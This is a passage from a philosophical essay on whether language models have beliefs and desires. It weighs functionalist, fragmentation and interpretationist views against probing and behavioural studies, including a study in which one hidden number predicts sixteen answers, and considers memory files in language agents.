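Lewis's rule that a term names its nearest realization, if that is near enough, falls between these theories but leaves it vague how near is near enough. Stich's doubts apply most strongly to cases where this is unclear. They would not apply to a model in which swapping one internal state reliably changed the answer, the inference and the choice together. Finding such a state would also be the clearest evidence against eliminativism about that model. The case for eliminativism gets stronger if searches with different methods keep finding that each intervention changes only one kind of output, and if the mechanisms they find can only be described together by listing them.

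### Settling for part of the role

If different states fill different parts of the belief role, a philosopher who follows Lewis could pick the state that comes closest to filling all of it. Suppose the prompt sets a state in a travel assistant that controls both what the assistant tells the traveller about the bridge and what it infers about the bus, while a different mechanism picks the route. The first state plays much of the belief role, so the philosopher could call it the belief and treat a route across the closed bridge as a failure to act on it. This would be unreasonable if the state usually had no effect on the route, since Lewis's definition concerns what a state typically does. The choice would also be harder to defend if a second state came equally close.

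Desire has a similarly loose standard. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes how the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the view that language models have desires. They list eight features of desire and require a system to have enough of them. The features include a disposition to do what one believes will bring the outcome about, pleasure when it seems to have come about, and attention to information that bears on it. A state in a model might meet the conditions on action and attention but have nothing that corresponds to pleasure. The list does not weight the features, so it does not settle whether that would be enough.

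Another option is to say that several states each fill part of a role. The travel assistant would have one state that guides its statements and another that guides its routes, and a careful speaker would report both instead of asking what it "really" believes. People already talk this way about a friend who insists that flying is safe but always takes the train. This description would be wrong if swapping an earlier state changed both states, and through them both outputs. The earlier state would then be the better candidate, and the two later ones would only be steps between it and the outputs.

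### Beliefs divided by context

On a fragmented view of the mind, a person has several systems of belief and uses different ones in different situations. Lewis reported that he once thought Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. The three beliefs can't all be true, but he relied on different ones at different times and didn't notice the inconsistency.

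Fragmentation is easy to confuse with scattered roles, because both produce inconsistency. A fragment still does everything that a belief does, but only in some contexts, whereas a scattered mechanism does one part of a belief's work wherever that work comes up. An experiment could separate them. A researcher finds the state for the closed bridge while the model is planning a trip, then swaps it to "open" there and looks for the matching state while the model is summarising local news. The predictions for the swap are:

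| | While planning a trip | While summarising the news |
|---|---|---|
| One common state | Bus answer and route both change | Both change |
| Fragmented beliefs | Both change | Neither changes |
| Scattered roles | Only one of them changes | The same one changes |

The researcher would have to make the same edit in each context and ask both questions each time. Fragmentation would become less appealing if the number of fragments kept growing with the number of contexts tested. A model with a new fragment for every wording of a question would have a collection of responses rather than a system of belief in any context.

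### Views that need no inner occupant

Unlike the positions above, dispositional views don't look for beliefs among a model's inner states. For the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, to believe something is to fit, well enough, a profile of how believers tend to act, feel and think. He describes a driver who has read that the bridge on his way to work is closed but absent-mindedly drives towards it anyway. On Schwitzgebel's view, the driver fits part of the profile, and once we have described which part, there is no further question about which inner state is his real belief. A model that correctly says the bridge is closed but then routes a traveller across it could also fit only part of the profile.

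Interpretationism, a similar view, holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes this definition from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's well-known version, anything whose behaviour we can predict richly and reliably in this way is a believer, whatever it has inside.

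Clark's *Dealing in Futures* reaches a similar position from the evidence of brain damage. Injuries can take away oddly specific parts of what ordinary speech treats as one ability, such as knowing a person. Clark concludes that talk of belief describes the skills of a whole organism, which may have very different inner causes. He thinks the complex behaviour we require before calling something a believer comes with a fragmented interior. If so, finding the roles spread across several states would not count against belief.

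Philosophers have long objected that this view counts too many things as believers. A robot that looks up its reaction to every situation in an enormous table, or a human-looking body that Martians steer from far away, might behave just as predictably as a believer. Clark agrees that these are not believers and adds two requirements, that a believer can judge that an earlier use of a concept was a mistake, and that it has conscious experience. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, replies that his cat probably fails the first requirement, although his family are sure that it has beliefs. He concludes that philosophers, himself included, should stop announcing what ordinary people think about belief and find out.

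### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested how well beliefs predict the behaviour of nine language models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used three subjects:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease
- whether a player in a game of Werewolf is secretly the werewolf
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result

The model received 16 separate prompts for each of 500 cases per subject. Three were questions about how likely the event was, and 13 were requests for a yes-or-no decision that depended on it.

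Twelve of the decisions came with explicit stakes. In one version the model could accept a bet that wins r points if the event happens and loses one point if it doesn't. If p is the probability of the event, the bet is worth taking when pr > 1 − p, so when

p > 1 ÷ (r + 1)

When r = 2, the threshold is one third. Other prompts presented the same choice by stating a threshold or by giving penalties for the two kinds of error.

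Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For each decision j,

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z)

where logit(z) = ln(z ÷ (1 − z)) and βⱼ is positive, so that a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. Suppose that α is 2.77 and β is 4 (invented values). The model then accepts half the time when z is one third, 94 percent of the time when z is 0.5, and 6 percent of the time when z is 0.2. Fixing this simple form matters. With a flexible enough formula, one number could encode any behaviour whatever, just as an unrestricted mapping can find any algorithm in a network.

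They estimated z, a single hidden number, from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the outcomes correctly in 80 to 95 percent of comparisons, against 50 percent for guessing. The method also worked well on a subject and a way of framing the stakes that were not used in the fitting. Using two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was a bet. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

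This study provides the best behavioural evidence that language models act as if they had degrees of belief. Unlike most probing studies, it changed the stakes in the prompts but kept the question about the world the same, so the same estimated belief had to produce different choices under different aims. But the study covers single decisions about one yes-or-no question at a time. It did not test whether a model that thinks a player is the werewolf also draws the right conclusions about the other players.

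### What behaviour leaves open

The scattered-roles model predicts the same success, because separate mechanisms for reporting a probability and for ordering a test would both respond to the same patient's record. The hidden number z summarizes the answers, and the method does not show where z is in the network or whether it is in one place.

In one of their experiments, they had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about a case, and then asked for a probability several times after each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to one case. Answers that followed the same reasoning also generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning. The common cause of a model's answers therefore includes the text it has just written, as well as the case and the weights. It is not known which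 activations carry that text's influence.

An interpretationist can accept all this, because on that view having a belief doesn't consist in being in a particular inner state. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief needs a particular kind of inner state, and accept that a sceptic could grant every result and still deny that the models believe anything. Whether there is a common state still matters for predicting what a model will do after a change. If further training altered how a model reports probabilities, its decisions would change too only if they depended on the same state. Interpretationism about a model would be harder to defend if no assignment of beliefs and desires predicted what it does, for instance because it regularly reports that the bridge is closed and still recommends crossing it, with nothing in the stakes to explain why.

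Goldstein and Levinstein think a model's beliefs are easier to study through its internals than through its behaviour, because researchers have complete access to the internals but less behavioural evidence than they have for humans. Friedman and Duede recommend starting with behaviour in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*. They give an example from neuroscience, where researchers had mapped how weakly electric fish respond to broad electrical signals. Watching the fish hunt showed that prey produce narrow signals, which led researchers to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

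### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede's most specific objection is that probes cannot tell belief from acceptance. To accept a proposition, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent while privately doubting it. Like belief, acceptance influences what a person does, has to be fairly coherent, and can be about any subject, so a state that merely records acceptance could pass the usual tests for belief. However, belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance shifts with the practical stakes.

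A probe fitted to labelled sentences won't separate belief from acceptance, since the labels don't mention the stakes. But researchers could combine probing with changes to the stakes. For example, they could hold fixed the evidence about whether a bridge is open, vary what a traveller stands to lose, and record the decoded state each time. A belief should stay the same even when the chosen route changes. If the state moves towards "closed" as the cost of a mistake rises, it is closer to acceptance. Varying the evidence under fixed stakes should then change a belief but not a purely practical acceptance.

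Smolin and Wilder's data are relevant here but inconclusive. If a model's acceptance shifted by a fixed amount (on the logit scale) with each change in the stakes, αⱼ in their formula would absorb the shift, and the predictions would be equally good. However, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they display acted close to the thresholds that the prompts implied. A model that simply accepted more or less as the stakes changed could do this only if the shifts happened to match what a fixed belief and the stated payoffs would produce. Belief is therefore the simpler explanation for that model's behavior, though only at the level of its outputs.

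### Attitudes on record

The philosopher David Chalmers proposes using evidence from both mechanisms and behaviour to explain an AI system through its attitudes to propositions, a programme he calls propositional interpretability. One goal is thought logging, a running record of what the system believes, wants and considers likely. A list of active concepts, like the one the J-lens gives, would not be enough for this. Researchers would also need a theory of what gives an inner state its content and makes it one attitude instead of another.

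If no single state fills the roles of belief and desire, a log of a model's beliefs and desires would contain conflicting entries, some based on what the model is about to say and others on what it is about to do. The log could still be useful if it reported both. It would fail if its entries predicted the model's behavior no better than the model's own statements do, or if changing the logged states in the network did not change the model's later behavior.

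In some systems, a stored record may fill the roles even if no single state inside the model does. A language agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and stores observations, conclusions and plans between calls, often as ordinary English sentences. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents can have beliefs and desires. Friedman and Duede report that, on this account, desires must have content and causal powers, and common-sense generalisations must be largely true of them. Meeting these conditions comes close to satisfying Lewis's Ramsey sentence, with sentences in a file filling the roles. If the agent's file says that the bridge is closed, new observations can change that line, and the program can supply it to the model whenever the model answers a question, draws a conclusion or picks a route. Unlike a pattern of activation, the line lasts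 between calls. An experimenter can also delete it without changing any other line, much as a person can forget where the keys are and forget nothing else.

A sentence's location in the file could also mark it as accepted, whereas the text of a model's reasoning has no such marker. A program might keep one list for what the agent takes to be true and another for its goals. But the network still determines how each line affects its output. A line that conflicts with what the network learned in training may have no effect, and most of the knowledge needed to infer a cancelled bus from a closed bridge was never in the file. The written line would then be at most part of what fills the role, or a note that the model consults.

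This claim is the easiest to test, because editing a file is much easier than editing activations. A researcher changes "closed" to "open" in the agent's memory file, asks about the bridge and the bus, and has the agent plan the trip. If all three results match the edit, both for ordinary facts and for facts the model has no other information about, the written memory fills the role of a belief in that agent. If the answers match the edit but the route does not, different states again fill the roles, one in the file and one in the network.
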